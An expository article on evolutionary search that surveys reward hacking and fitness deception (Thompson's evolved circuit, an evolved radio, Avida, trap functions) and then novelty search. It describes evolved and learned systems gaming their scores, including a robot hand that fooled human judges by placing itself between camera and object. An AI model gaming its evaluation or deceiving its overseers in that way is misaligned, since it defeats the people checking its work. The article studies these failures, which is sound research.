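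The most thoroughly documented invention of this kind is an electronic circuit evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes evolving it on a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's logic cells and had no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to time signals about 100,000 times longer. Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, which the computer tested on the real chip. With 50 candidates per generation, 5,000 generations and five seconds per test, the run took two to three weeks.

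The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to adjust it in advance because a circuit that copied its input to its output could get a small score from slight distortions in the measuring equipment, and searches became trapped at this local optimum. He multiplied the readings for the two tones by constants that differed by less than 1%, which was enough to give such circuits a score of zero.

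The final circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, and needed only 32 cells. A few of those cells had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that human designers normally try to exclude.

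Whether this circuit met the intent depends on what the designer wanted it for. It worked across the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during evolution, but its output became unsteady when Thompson warmed or cooled the chip beyond that range. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. This is a fine result for a study of what silicon can do, but a manufacturer who needed thousands of identical devices would call it a failure and could describe the circuit as another candidate that exploited incidental conditions of the test.

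In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a case that was both an exploit and an invention. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a circuit, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the 25 kHz target.

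Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed stable for the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted. These circuits exploited the reward for a strong signal but were useless as oscillators. They were still remarkable as radios, because nobody had supplied a sensor for radio waves or built into the search any information that they were present. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced such a radio, since its programmer would have had to decide beforehand that radio waves mattered.

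The two categories in the collection are also less distinct than their headings imply. In an experiment by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as an elegant solution, but a fixed count would fail on a trail of a different length, just as the eating networks would fail if food and poison stopped alternating. The main difference is that Ellefsen and colleagues were studying learning, and their networks solved the task without it.

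### How often does it happen?

The 2018 collection cannot be used to estimate how often evolved solutions satisfy the score but miss the intent, because it does not count the searches that went as planned. Its organizers used mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 concern welcome surprises or parallels with biology rather than exploits. The collection is still good evidence that exploits take many forms and arise in unrelated systems, since the people who ran the experiments described them first-hand.

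The selection of cases could make these failures look more or less common than they are. People are more likely to submit a dramatic or funny failure than a dull success. But papers usually describe only the final, working experiment, and Lehman (2019) argues in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that researchers may underestimate reward hacking because failed scores go unreported. The collection also contains only exploits that someone noticed. Krcah's score jumped tenfold, Feldt's controllers appeared too soon and Ofria's programs sped up when they should not have, but an exploit that raised the score by a plausible amount might have passed as a success.

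Lehman and colleagues say that evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. They base this on long experience rather than measurement, and suggest a survey to find out how often such surprises occur. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues doesn't measure this either, since it presents 26 chosen anecdotes. Layzell's experiment comes closer to a count because it reports that ten of 20 runs succeeded, but Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten produced radios.

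### Patching and rerunning

Designers usually fix an exploit by watching what evolved, working out how it scored so well, changing the score or the simulator, and running the search again. This was enough for Sims and for Ellefsen and colleagues, who faced exploits that each had a single cause and were obvious once someone looked. For this reason, Lehman and colleagues advise designers to look at their evolved solutions regularly instead of relying on the scores.

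After designers fix one loophole, the next run may find another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between atoms as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next run's solution violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. Safeguards can also create loopholes. When researchers limited the processor time that GenProg's programs could use, it produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping used no processor time.

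Designers can prevent some of these failures by checking more before they start. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of how signalling evolves, describes rebuilding a commercial robot in a simulator and verifying each component before use. The score counts only the time that robots spend over food, because a bonus for signalling would have made signals part of the objective. Such checks reduce the number of loopholes but don't guarantee that none remain. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacks were still common in searches where a language model writes the changes to programs, even after an automated critic had reviewed the set-up.

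Lehman points out that the harm a flawed score can do before it is patched depends on where the search takes place. In a simulation, a bad score wastes the researcher's time and some computation. A robot that evolves in an office among people can do damage before anyone has found the flaw, so even the first version of its score must be safe. Lehman's example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it removes, and so makes new messes to clean up. Evolving the robot in simulation first would avoid that danger only if the simulation included the situations that later cause trouble. Simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics usually contain little beyond the task, so the robot has nothing valuable to break there.

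This is an argument about risk, not a finding, because Lehman describes no accident with an evolved robot. But it does show that patching worked in the cases above because the designers could see the failure, it harmed nobody, and they could start again.

Lehman suggests that people could judge candidates during the search, which would bring in knowledge that a fixed formula leaves out. But people tire quickly and can be fooled. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot, which learned by trial and error rather than evolution, placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers patched this by adding visual cues to help people judge depth.

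## Why can rewarding progress keep search from reaching its goal?

Patching a score helps when the top-scoring candidate is not what the designer wanted. But a search can also fail when the best candidate is exactly what the designer wants, because the small improvements that selection rewards may lead elsewhere. Researchers call this deception. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens only when they push them together. Someone who judged each move by how far apart it brought the fingers would reject pushing them together.

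Testing every possible candidate and keeping the top scorer would find the intended solution in a case of deception, but the exploit in a case of reward hacking. The same behaviour can be an example of either. If falling over outscores every possible walk, a creature that falls is reward hacking. If a good walk would score more, but the population has filled with fallers whose mutants all score lower than they do, the problem is deception.

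### A four-bit trap

Suppose each genotype is a string of four bits. The designer wants 1111, which gets the highest score, 4. Any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. Steepest ascent, one of the simplest kinds of search, tries every one-bit change, makes the best one, and repeats until no change improves the score.

| Number of ones | Strings | Score | Where steepest ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
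| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1111 |

Changing the first bit of 0111 raises the score from 0 to 4. In 0011, changing a 0 to a 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while changing a 1 to a 0 raises it to 2, so the search moves toward 0000. Steepest ascent therefore reaches 1111 from only 5 of the 16 starting strings.

Joining ten of these blocks gives a 40-bit string whose score is the sum of the block scores. The search succeeds only if all ten blocks start in the right place, which has a probability of (5/16)^10, or about 9 in a million. An even chance of success would require about 78,000 random starts. Random mutation can in principle escape by flipping all four bits of a block at once, but if each of the 40 bits flips with probability 1/40, only about one child in 6.4 million has exactly the four bits of a particular block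 flipped.

### Two meanings of deception

Genetic algorithms evolve strings, usually of bits, by mutation and crossover. A common explanation of why crossover helps is that it combines short patterns with good average scores, called building blocks, into longer, even better patterns. In 1987, David Goldberg defined a problem as deceptive for genetic algorithms when good building blocks combine into a bad whole.

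In the trap, strings that begin with 0 have an average fitness of 1.5, and strings that begin with 1 average 1.125. The same is true at every position, so the best one-bit patterns combine into 0000. Patterns of 0s also have higher averages than patterns of 1s at lengths two and three. Strings that begin with 00 average 2, compared with 1.25 for 11, and strings that begin with 000 average 2.5, compared with 2 for 111.

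*Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) gives conditions that are together sufficient to make a problem deceptive in this way. In the trap, one of them requires 0000 and one of its neighbours to have a higher combined score than 1111 and one of its neighbours, which they do, by 5 to 4. If 1111 scored 100 instead of 4, the condition would fail, and strings that begin with 1 would average about 13. The best one-bit patterns would then combine into 1111. Steepest ascent would still reach 1111 from only 5 of the 16 strings, because it compares the scores of neighbouring strings and doesn't use these averages.

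Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely, to describe a problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in a reasonable time, because following the rising score leads to local optima. This definition covers both versions of the trap, as well as problems such as walking that have no obvious building blocks. But "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and a designer may discover that a problem is deceptive only after a search fails. The looser definition also tends to combine two faults, misleading scores and scores that give no information until the search is almost finished.

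### Encoding and variation operators

The same goal can be deceptive under one encoding and easy under another. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, note that deception is strictly a property of how a designer represents a problem. In the trap, suppose the designer swaps the designs that 1111 and 0001 build. Every design keeps its score, but the best one is now only one bit away from 0000, and steepest ascent finds it from 11 of the 16 starting strings. With ten blocks, the chance of success rises from 9 in a million to about 2.4%. However, the designer would already have to know the best design to choose this swap, and Forrest and Mitchell say that finding a suitable transformation is usually intractable.

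Changing the variation operator can have the same effect. If a mutation could invert a whole block, it would turn 0000 into 1111 in one step, and steepest ascent would succeed from every starting string. The designer would need to know which bits belong together, but not which setting is best. *Gray Box Optimization for Mk Landscapes* proves that an optimizer with access to the separate parts of a score can efficiently solve problems made of small independent blocks. In the ten-block trap, such an optimizer would only need to try all 16 settings of each block, or 160 in total.

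Crossover can also help search reach a goal that steepest ascent often misses. In *GA-Easy Does Not Imply Steepest-Ascent Optimizable*, Stewart Wilson (1991) built strings from three-bit blocks that each score 3 for 111, 2 for 000, 1 for two ones and 0 for a single one. Steepest ascent fails from half the starting points in each block, even though a one gives a higher average score than a zero at every position. With ten blocks, steepest ascent would need about 709 independent climbers and some 319,000 evaluations for an even chance of finding the best string. A genetic algorithm with a population of 708 found it in all ten runs, using about 21,000 evaluations per run.

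Wilson's explanation is that each climber gets some blocks right and crossover can combine them. This is plausible, but the paper reports no run without crossover. Having each block's bits next to each other also helps, because a single random cut in a 30-bit string falls inside a particular block only 2 times in 29. If the block's bits were ten places apart, a cut would separate them 20 times in 29. Louis and Rawlins's *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception* likewise describes partly deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms with crossover and hard for hill-climbers.

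### Are deceptive problems the only hard ones?

Whitley held that a problem is challenging only if it has some degree of deception (Das and Whitley, 1991, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*). If a problem has no deception, the better value at each position in a string is the one with the higher average score. A search can therefore test random strings, compare the averages one position at a time, and combine the higher-scoring values.

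Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected to treating deception as the main explanation of difficulty. One criticism was that the averages assume every string is equally common, which selection soon makes untrue. Once a population's blocks are all either 0000 or 1111, blocks that begin with 1 average 4 and blocks that begin with 0 average 3, which reverses the original order.

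Forrest and Mitchell add that genetic algorithms can easily solve slightly deceptive problems and can struggle with problems that have no deception. For example, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Mitchell, Forrest and Holland divided 64 bits into eight blocks and gave 8 points for each block that was all ones, with bonuses for completing certain larger groups of blocks. An incomplete block earned nothing. A hill-climber never found the best string in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each. A genetic algorithm found it in 590 generations on average, or about 75,000 evaluations.

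The Royal Road problem doesn't fully refute Whitley. A rough calculation suggests that comparing average scores over 30,000 random strings would identify the right value at all 64 positions with about 99% probability. The problem is hard for some algorithms and easy for others. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest note that even a simple hill-climber had outperformed a genetic algorithm on a Royal Road function. The hill-climber flipped one random bit at a time and kept any change that did not lower the score, so it could move between strings with equal scores.

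Reiko Tanese's functions are harder to reconcile with Whitley's claim. Short patterns in these functions all have the same average score, so comparing them gives no information. Genetic algorithms did badly on the functions, and hill-climbing did better. Forrest and Mitchell attribute this mainly to overlap between the parts of the score, and partly to the lack of information in short patterns. They regard both as separate from deception. Whitley's claim would hold here only if a score that gives no early guidance also counted as deceptive.

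Forrest and Mitchell also question whether missing the best solution should always count as failure. Ten blocks of 0000 score 30 out of a possible 40, and a designer who only needs a decent result may be satisfied with that.

### How a complex function evolved in Avida

The Avida experiment by Lenski and colleagues shows what happens when a score gives no guidance, and what the route to a goal looks like when one exists. EQU, the hardest of their logic functions, evolved in almost half the populations when simpler functions also earned rewards. When only EQU did, programs earned nothing for getting partway to it, and it never evolved. (Zero successes in 50 runs is still compatible with a chance of up to about 6% per run.)

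The remaining selection for fast copying may even have moved those populations further from evolving EQU. Their programs tended to become shorter, whereas programs in the populations that evolved EQU had usually grown longer first. The study did not test whether this difference in length affected the outcome.

Because Avida records every ancestor, the researchers could trace each successful lineage mutation by mutation. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting each birth in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent as one step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by about 3% or less and may have survived by luck, but two lowered it by more than half.

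One of these two harmful mutations came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded functions, and only two individuals ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed it in the first program that could perform EQU, that program could no longer perform EQU. So the mutation was a stepping stone, an intermediate from which a better candidate can be reached, even though it made the program much worse at the time.

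In five of the 23 successful populations, a harmful mutation came immediately before EQU, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. A search that accepted only improvements could not have taken those three routes, though it might have found others.

The lineages also show why rewarding simpler functions helped. In the closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for that function, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Across the 23 populations, the parent of the first EQU program could already perform four to eight simpler functions (median seven), though no single function was common to all the parents. The mutation that produced EQU usually destroyed at least one existing function, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

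Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they stacked the deck by choosing a complex function, EQU, that evolution could build from simpler, useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when they were not rewarded. This is a good answer about biology, where the question is whether complex features can evolve from simpler ones. The objection still matters for a designer, because the researchers knew that all nine functions could be built from the same elementary operation, and they set the rewards by how many of those operations each function needed. A designer with a less familiar goal may not know which simpler functions to reward.

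### Remedies that keep the goal

Graded tasks reward easier goals on the way to the final one. Avida rewarded all its functions at once, but designers often set tasks in sequence and move to the next once the population masters the current one. In either case, the designer has to know in advance which abilities the final goal builds on. With a sequence, the designer also has to choose the order and decide when to switch. Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals, the stepping stones may be impossible to identify beforehand.

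The Avida results suggest that a designer who can reward many possible stepping stones may not need to know which ones evolution will use. No matter which one or two of the eight simpler rewards the researchers left out, EQU still evolved in at least one of ten populations. The overall success rate was somewhat lower than with the full set of rewards, but the difference could have been due to chance.

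Rewarding correct intermediate steps can slow a search down if the rewards are too large. When Mitchell and colleagues removed the Royal Road bonuses for partly complete strings, leaving only the rewards for single blocks and the complete string, the average time to the optimum fell from 590 generations to 427. With the bonuses, a string with two suitable neighbouring blocks scored 32, while a string with one block scored 8. Copies of the two-block string quickly took over, along with any zeros it had elsewhere, and the population lost useful blocks from other strings. Without the bonus, the same two blocks scored 16, so the takeover was less severe.

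Diversity maintenance keeps several kinds of candidate in the population so that it does not fill with candidates near one local optimum. The designer does not need to know the route to the goal, but usually needs a measure of which candidates are meaningfully different. Two neural networks can have very different connections and make a robot walk in the same way, so protecting differences between genotypes may preserve many copies of the same behaviour. The method can also fail when there are too many local optima, and the ten-block trap has 1,024, counting the best string.

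Some versions need no measure of difference between designs. One makes candidates compete only with others of similar genetic age, which gives new lineages time to develop. Another rewards unusual scores instead of high ones. On a single four-bit trap, this would protect strings that score 0, which are one mutation away from 1111. It helps here only because these low-scoring strings happen to be close to the goal.

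Adding objectives lets a candidate that has stopped improving on one measure make progress on another. If the designer of the trap adds the number of ones as a second objective and uses Pareto selection, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111 are all worth keeping, because each is better than the others on one objective and worse on the other. The search can follow them to 1111. But if the designer adds the number of zeros instead, 0000 beats every string except 1111, and the trap gets worse. The designer therefore needs to know which additional measure rises along the route to the goal, and must check that the goal is still among the best solutions under the combined objectives.

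### Do ambitious objectives light a path to themselves?

Lehman and Stanley believe all these remedies leave the underlying problem unsolved. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they propose that most ambitious objectives do not guide search along a path that reaches them. A fitness function usually measures how closely a candidate resembles the goal or how well it does the final task. But the stepping stones to a distant goal may not resemble it, just as the flatworm ancestors of humans did not resemble humans. They argue that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful such a score is early in the search.

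They support this by observing that natural evolution, art and technology have produced remarkable things without a single fixed goal, and that attempts to evolve specific pictures already discovered on the website Picbreeder did poorly. The first part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Natural evolution produced human beings, but nobody had specified them in advance. This shows that a process without a final goal can make complex things, but not that it would reach a particular thing a designer wants.

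In Lehman and Stanley's test on 360 random mazes, every method they tried did worse as the shortest route grew longer, including novelty search and random selection, so this decline alone is not evidence that the score is misleading. They acknowledge that novelty search also struggles to reach specific ambitious goals. They also cite a theorem that no search method works well on every problem, but it applies equally to methods that ignore the goal.

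A search can also fail to reach a distant goal without getting trapped. Kaznatcheev argues in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* that on some fitness landscapes, evolution cannot reach even a local optimum in a reasonable time. A search there could keep improving indefinitely.

The word "most" is the least supported part of the claim that most ambitious objectives mislead search. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of ambitious objectives and counted how many mislead a search, and it is unclear what would qualify as ambitious. The claim is true by definition if "ambitious" means only that direct search fails, but it has counterexamples if "ambitious" means that the result would impress an engineer. Thompson's circuit for telling two tones apart evolved under a score that directly measured how well it separated them, with a small adjustment to remove one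 local optimum. The logic function EQU was also rewarded in every population that evolved it.

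## What happens when novelty is rewarded instead of the goal?

If a rising score can lead a search away from its goal, the designer could stop rewarding progress towards it. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, breeds from the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced, whether useful or not. The program still checks each candidate against the goal, but only so that the search can stop when one meets it.

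Lehman and Stanley illustrate novelty search with a two-legged robot learning to walk. At first, almost every controller makes the robot fall over. A score based on distance favours the controllers that make it fall furthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search instead rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has found the easy ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright briefly to do anything new, and later it has to take a step.

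Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not wander forever, because physics and the robot's body limit what the robot can do, and many genotypes produce the same behaviour. For example, many different neural networks would drive a robot into the same corner of a room, and after the first few, the rest would receive little reward.

### The algorithm

Novelty search needs few changes to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor might be the coordinates of the place where it stops. The program then repeats five steps:

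1. Test each new candidate and record its descriptor.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours, meaning the k most similar descriptors in the current population and the archive.
3. Average the distances to those neighbours. The average is the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. Choose the highest-scoring candidates as parents.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 3, and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). A new robot stops at (3, 4). Its score is its average distance from its three nearest neighbours, regardless of where the goal is. Those distances are 5, 4 and 3, so it scores 4 and enters the archive. If the next robot stops at the same place, its three nearest neighbours are 0, 3 and 4 units away, so it scores only 2.33 and stays out.

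Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, and most later studies used the same value. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) tried six values from 1 to 199 on six mazes. With every kind of archive they tested, 15 was either the best value or not significantly worse than the best.

The archive is supposed to stop the search from returning to behaviours it has already left. Its exact form seems to matter less than that purpose suggests. Gomes and colleagues got better results from archiving random candidates than from archiving the most novel ones. With k set to 5, searches without an archive succeeded about as often as the best searches with one. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that the archive also has the important effect of offsetting the biases that a poor descriptor introduces.

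### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first tested novelty search on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured its distance to the walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. They evolved its neural network with NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds connections and nodes. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal, and each run could last up to 250,000 evaluations.

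Experiments in two mazes compared three ways of choosing parents, with the other NEAT settings kept the same. Fitness-based search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search scored it by how much its finishing position differed from those of other robots. The third method gave every robot a random score. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and in the hard maze the search had to pass through areas of much lower fitness to reach it.

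| | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, successful runs out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Medium maze, mean evaluations to a solution | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, successful runs out of 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |

On the hard maze, successful novelty search runs took 35,109 evaluations on average. Restarting each search until it succeeded would take more than three million evaluations per success for fitness-based search and about 42,000 for novelty search. NEAT already maintains diversity by making similar networks share their fitness, so a lack of diversity maintenance can't explain the difference.

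The experiment shows that this score misled the search when selection used it alone. It doesn't show that information about the goal is useless, because none of the three methods combined novelty with fitness. The goal was also still part of the set-up, since four of the robot's sensors pointed towards it.

The second test used a simulated two-legged robot whose only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Each robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk, and a fall ended the trial. Fitness was the square of the distance travelled. For novelty search, the descriptor recorded the robot's position once a second so it could distinguish gaits that ended in the same place.

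Across 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Results varied more with novelty search, which had a standard deviation of 2.57 metres compared with 1.04.

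### Preferences hidden in the descriptor

The walking robot's descriptor made an extra metre add far more novelty at the end of a long walk than at the start, which may have contributed to the longer walks. To match the fitness function, Lehman and Stanley squared each robot's displacement from the starting point, and their novelty measure then squared the differences between descriptors. If robots walk in a straight line along one axis, two robots at 1 and 2 metres at a given second differ by (4 − 1)² = 9, while two at 9 and 10 metres differ by (100 − 81)² = 361.

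The design of the environment can also steer the search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, not a significant difference. A robot could now end somewhere new just by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction. With the walls in place, robots soon ran out of new places to stop unless they could get around obstacles, so navigating the maze was the easiest way to be novel.

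Lehman and Stanley also varied how much detail the descriptor recorded. They laid a grid over the enclosed hard maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with four squares, and 956 of the 960 runs solved the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest grid, with 16 squares, took about three times as long as the original descriptor. They also tried a more detailed descriptor that recorded the robot's position at 200 moments, giving 400 numbers, and performance did not fall significantly.

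Much more harm came from using fitness itself as the descriptor, so that novelty meant finishing at a new distance from the goal. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. All robots that finished on the same circle around the goal now looked alike, even if one was stuck in a dead end and another was on the way to a solution. This was still better than ordinary fitness-based search. (In this comparison they give its total as four successes, instead of the three in their main result.)

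Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that these results depend on which candidates a descriptor treats as alike. They say it should give similar values to candidates whose descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness, and different values to candidates whose descendants have different chances.

One experiment tested novelty search on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. With position as the descriptor, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. Folding the grid in half then made pairs of squares share a descriptor. A fold along the line from start to goal paired squares that were equally far from the goal, and cut the average to 27,427. A fold along the other diagonal left just as many descriptors but gave the goal the same one as the starting corner,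 and only 6 of 70 runs found the goal.

The search also suffered when the descriptor recorded three other points irrelevant to the goal, and 29 of 70 runs failed to finish within two million evaluations. Coarse descriptors did harm once their cells were larger than the mutations, because the search inside each cell was random and rarely got out.

These results seem to conflict with the success of the 400-number descriptor. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two descriptors, a robot's final position and eight positions along its route, and found no significant difference on the hard maze. The eight positions were strongly correlated there, so the longer descriptor added little information. On the medium maze, where the positions were less correlated, the final position alone worked better.

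A third maze did not fit this pattern. Its correlation was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, yet using the final position alone made the search much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect the cause was the maze's narrow corridors, where robots that had taken different routes got stuck in almost the same place. They admit the result is puzzling, and even experts might not have predicted which descriptor would work.

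Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that novelty search depends on prior knowledge connected to fitness, although it never uses fitness to choose parents. The designer has to know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they affect success. This requires less knowledge than identifying the stepping stones, and novelty search has a real advantage when the designer knows those features. In general, though, they think finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem.

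The same choice arises in current work. *Evolving Many Worlds*, published in April 2026, describes a search for varied simulated ecosystems. It scores each world's novelty against its eight nearest neighbours, using a handmade descriptor that separates collapse, oscillation, dominance and several kinds of coexistence. The descriptor ignores shape, spatial arrangement and colour, so a world with new patterns but familiar population dynamics would get a low novelty score. The system therefore adds a second score for how different the worlds look, as measured by an image-recognition network.

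Designers can also have a program learn the descriptor. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) does this for groups of robots, using a search that rewards only novelty. It then clusters the results and gives the user an example from each cluster. This avoids much of the conflict between novelty and the goal because the user wants a range of behaviours. The same is true of *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), which uses novelty search to produce varied test problems for other optimizers. The learned or chosen features still determine what counts as variety.

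### The cost of covering a large space

In *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argue that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviour space, the set of all possible descriptors. Candidates score higher in less crowded regions, so the search spreads out until it visits every region about equally often. They checked this model against a standard novelty search experiment.

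Sampling behaviours uniformly is much better than sampling genotypes at random. A program can only generate genotypes directly, and random genotypes mostly produce common behaviours, such as the spinning of Watson and Ficici's robots. Novelty search would soon have stopped rewarding robots for spinning.

The model describes where the search tends in the long run, but the search can still favour some candidates along the way. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that selection continues to favour evolvable candidates, which readily produce offspring with different behaviour, even after the search has reached the limits of the space. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand studied simplified versions of novelty search and reached the related conclusion that the archive settles into an evenly spaced covering of the space.

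If sampling is uniform, the chance of success depends on how much of the space is relevant to the goal. Gomes and colleagues counted the parts of their mazes that a robot never needs to cross as irrelevant. They estimated that these parts made up about 30% of their hard maze, but 99.5% of a maze that was open to the outside. Uniform sampling would therefore place only one robot in 200 in the relevant part of the open maze. This fits the poor results that Lehman and Stanley got after removing the walls.

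The size of the space also grows quickly with the number of independent features in the descriptor. If each feature has ten levels, two features give 100 combinations and six give a million. In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) measured how densely a growing archive could pack a space when each new point had to keep a minimum distance from the others. In their examples, the archive filled about 43% of the space in two dimensions, 21% in three and 0.5% in six. They recommend that designers reduce the number of dimensions whenever possible.

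In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) argued that the early successes of novelty search came from problems with a limited number of possible "different" solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, they found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) likewise warns that in a large space, novelty search may spend most of its effort in regions that never lead to a promising solution.

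Large behaviour spaces remain difficult for newer methods. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) tested methods that seek both good and varied candidates, using descriptors with 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. The methods performed much better if they could calculate how a small change to a candidate would alter its descriptor. That calculation isn't possible in many simulations, where the program can only run a candidate and record the result.

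### Combining novelty with fitness

Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. A robot that walks slightly better than its neighbours scores little higher for novelty if its behaviour is almost the same. This fits novelty search's failure to reach any of the 100 peaks in the diagnostic tests described earlier. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and then fitness to improve it, or rewarding both at once.

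Gomes and colleagues tested pure novelty search, pure fitness-based search, and several combinations of the two, running each method 30 times on each of six mazes. The mazes ranged from highly deceptive ones to ones where the main difficulty was the amount of irrelevant space. Two combinations succeeded significantly more often than all the other methods. One averaged each robot's novelty and fitness scores after putting them on the same scale, and the other treated novelty and fitness as separate objectives and used Pareto selection.

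The Pareto version explored the space almost as evenly as pure novelty search and found solutions faster and more reliably. A blend of 75% novelty and 25% fitness was little better than novelty alone, so the weights matter. These results cover only maze navigation, and Gomes and colleagues caution that the best weights may depend on the task.

This weakens the case for abandoning the goal entirely, but a blend isn't always better. Lehman and Stanley cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's experiment, in which novelty alone solved their maze fastest, while the blend found more exact solutions. Both approaches remain in use. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats them as separate problems and presents a version of its method for each.

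Searches in which a language model writes the new candidates also suggest that more novelty doesn't necessarily help. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared such searches across different models. The final result had almost no relation to the average novelty of a model's candidates or to their novelty in the first generation. Searches that frequently made small improvements on the best solution so far did better. These are correlations across searches, so they don't show what would happen if the designer rewarded novelty directly.

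### Minimal criteria

Minimal criteria novelty search restores some direction to the search without rewarding progress. The designer sets a pass-or-fail requirement, and any candidate that fails it gets a novelty score of zero. Candidates that pass compete on novelty alone and gain nothing by exceeding the requirement. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce to continue their lineages.

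In the maze without outer walls, a designer could require every robot to finish inside the original boundary. That would remove the reward for wandering into empty space while treating all places inside the maze alike. But some early robots must meet this requirement, because if they all fail, every score is zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

Gomes and colleagues tested a progressive version that avoids this problem by setting the requirement at the median fitness of the current generation. It did better than pure novelty search on two less deceptive mazes but worse on two highly deceptive ones. They concluded that it was generally ineffective, although it had worked well in earlier studies.

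The four-bit trap shows how such a criterion can fail. If a population contains each of the 16 strings once, the median score is 1. The four strings with three ones score 0, so they fail the criterion and get no credit for novelty. But they are the only strings that a single mutation can turn into 1111. Because the criterion uses the deceptive score, it removes the stepping stones that novelty search was meant to preserve.

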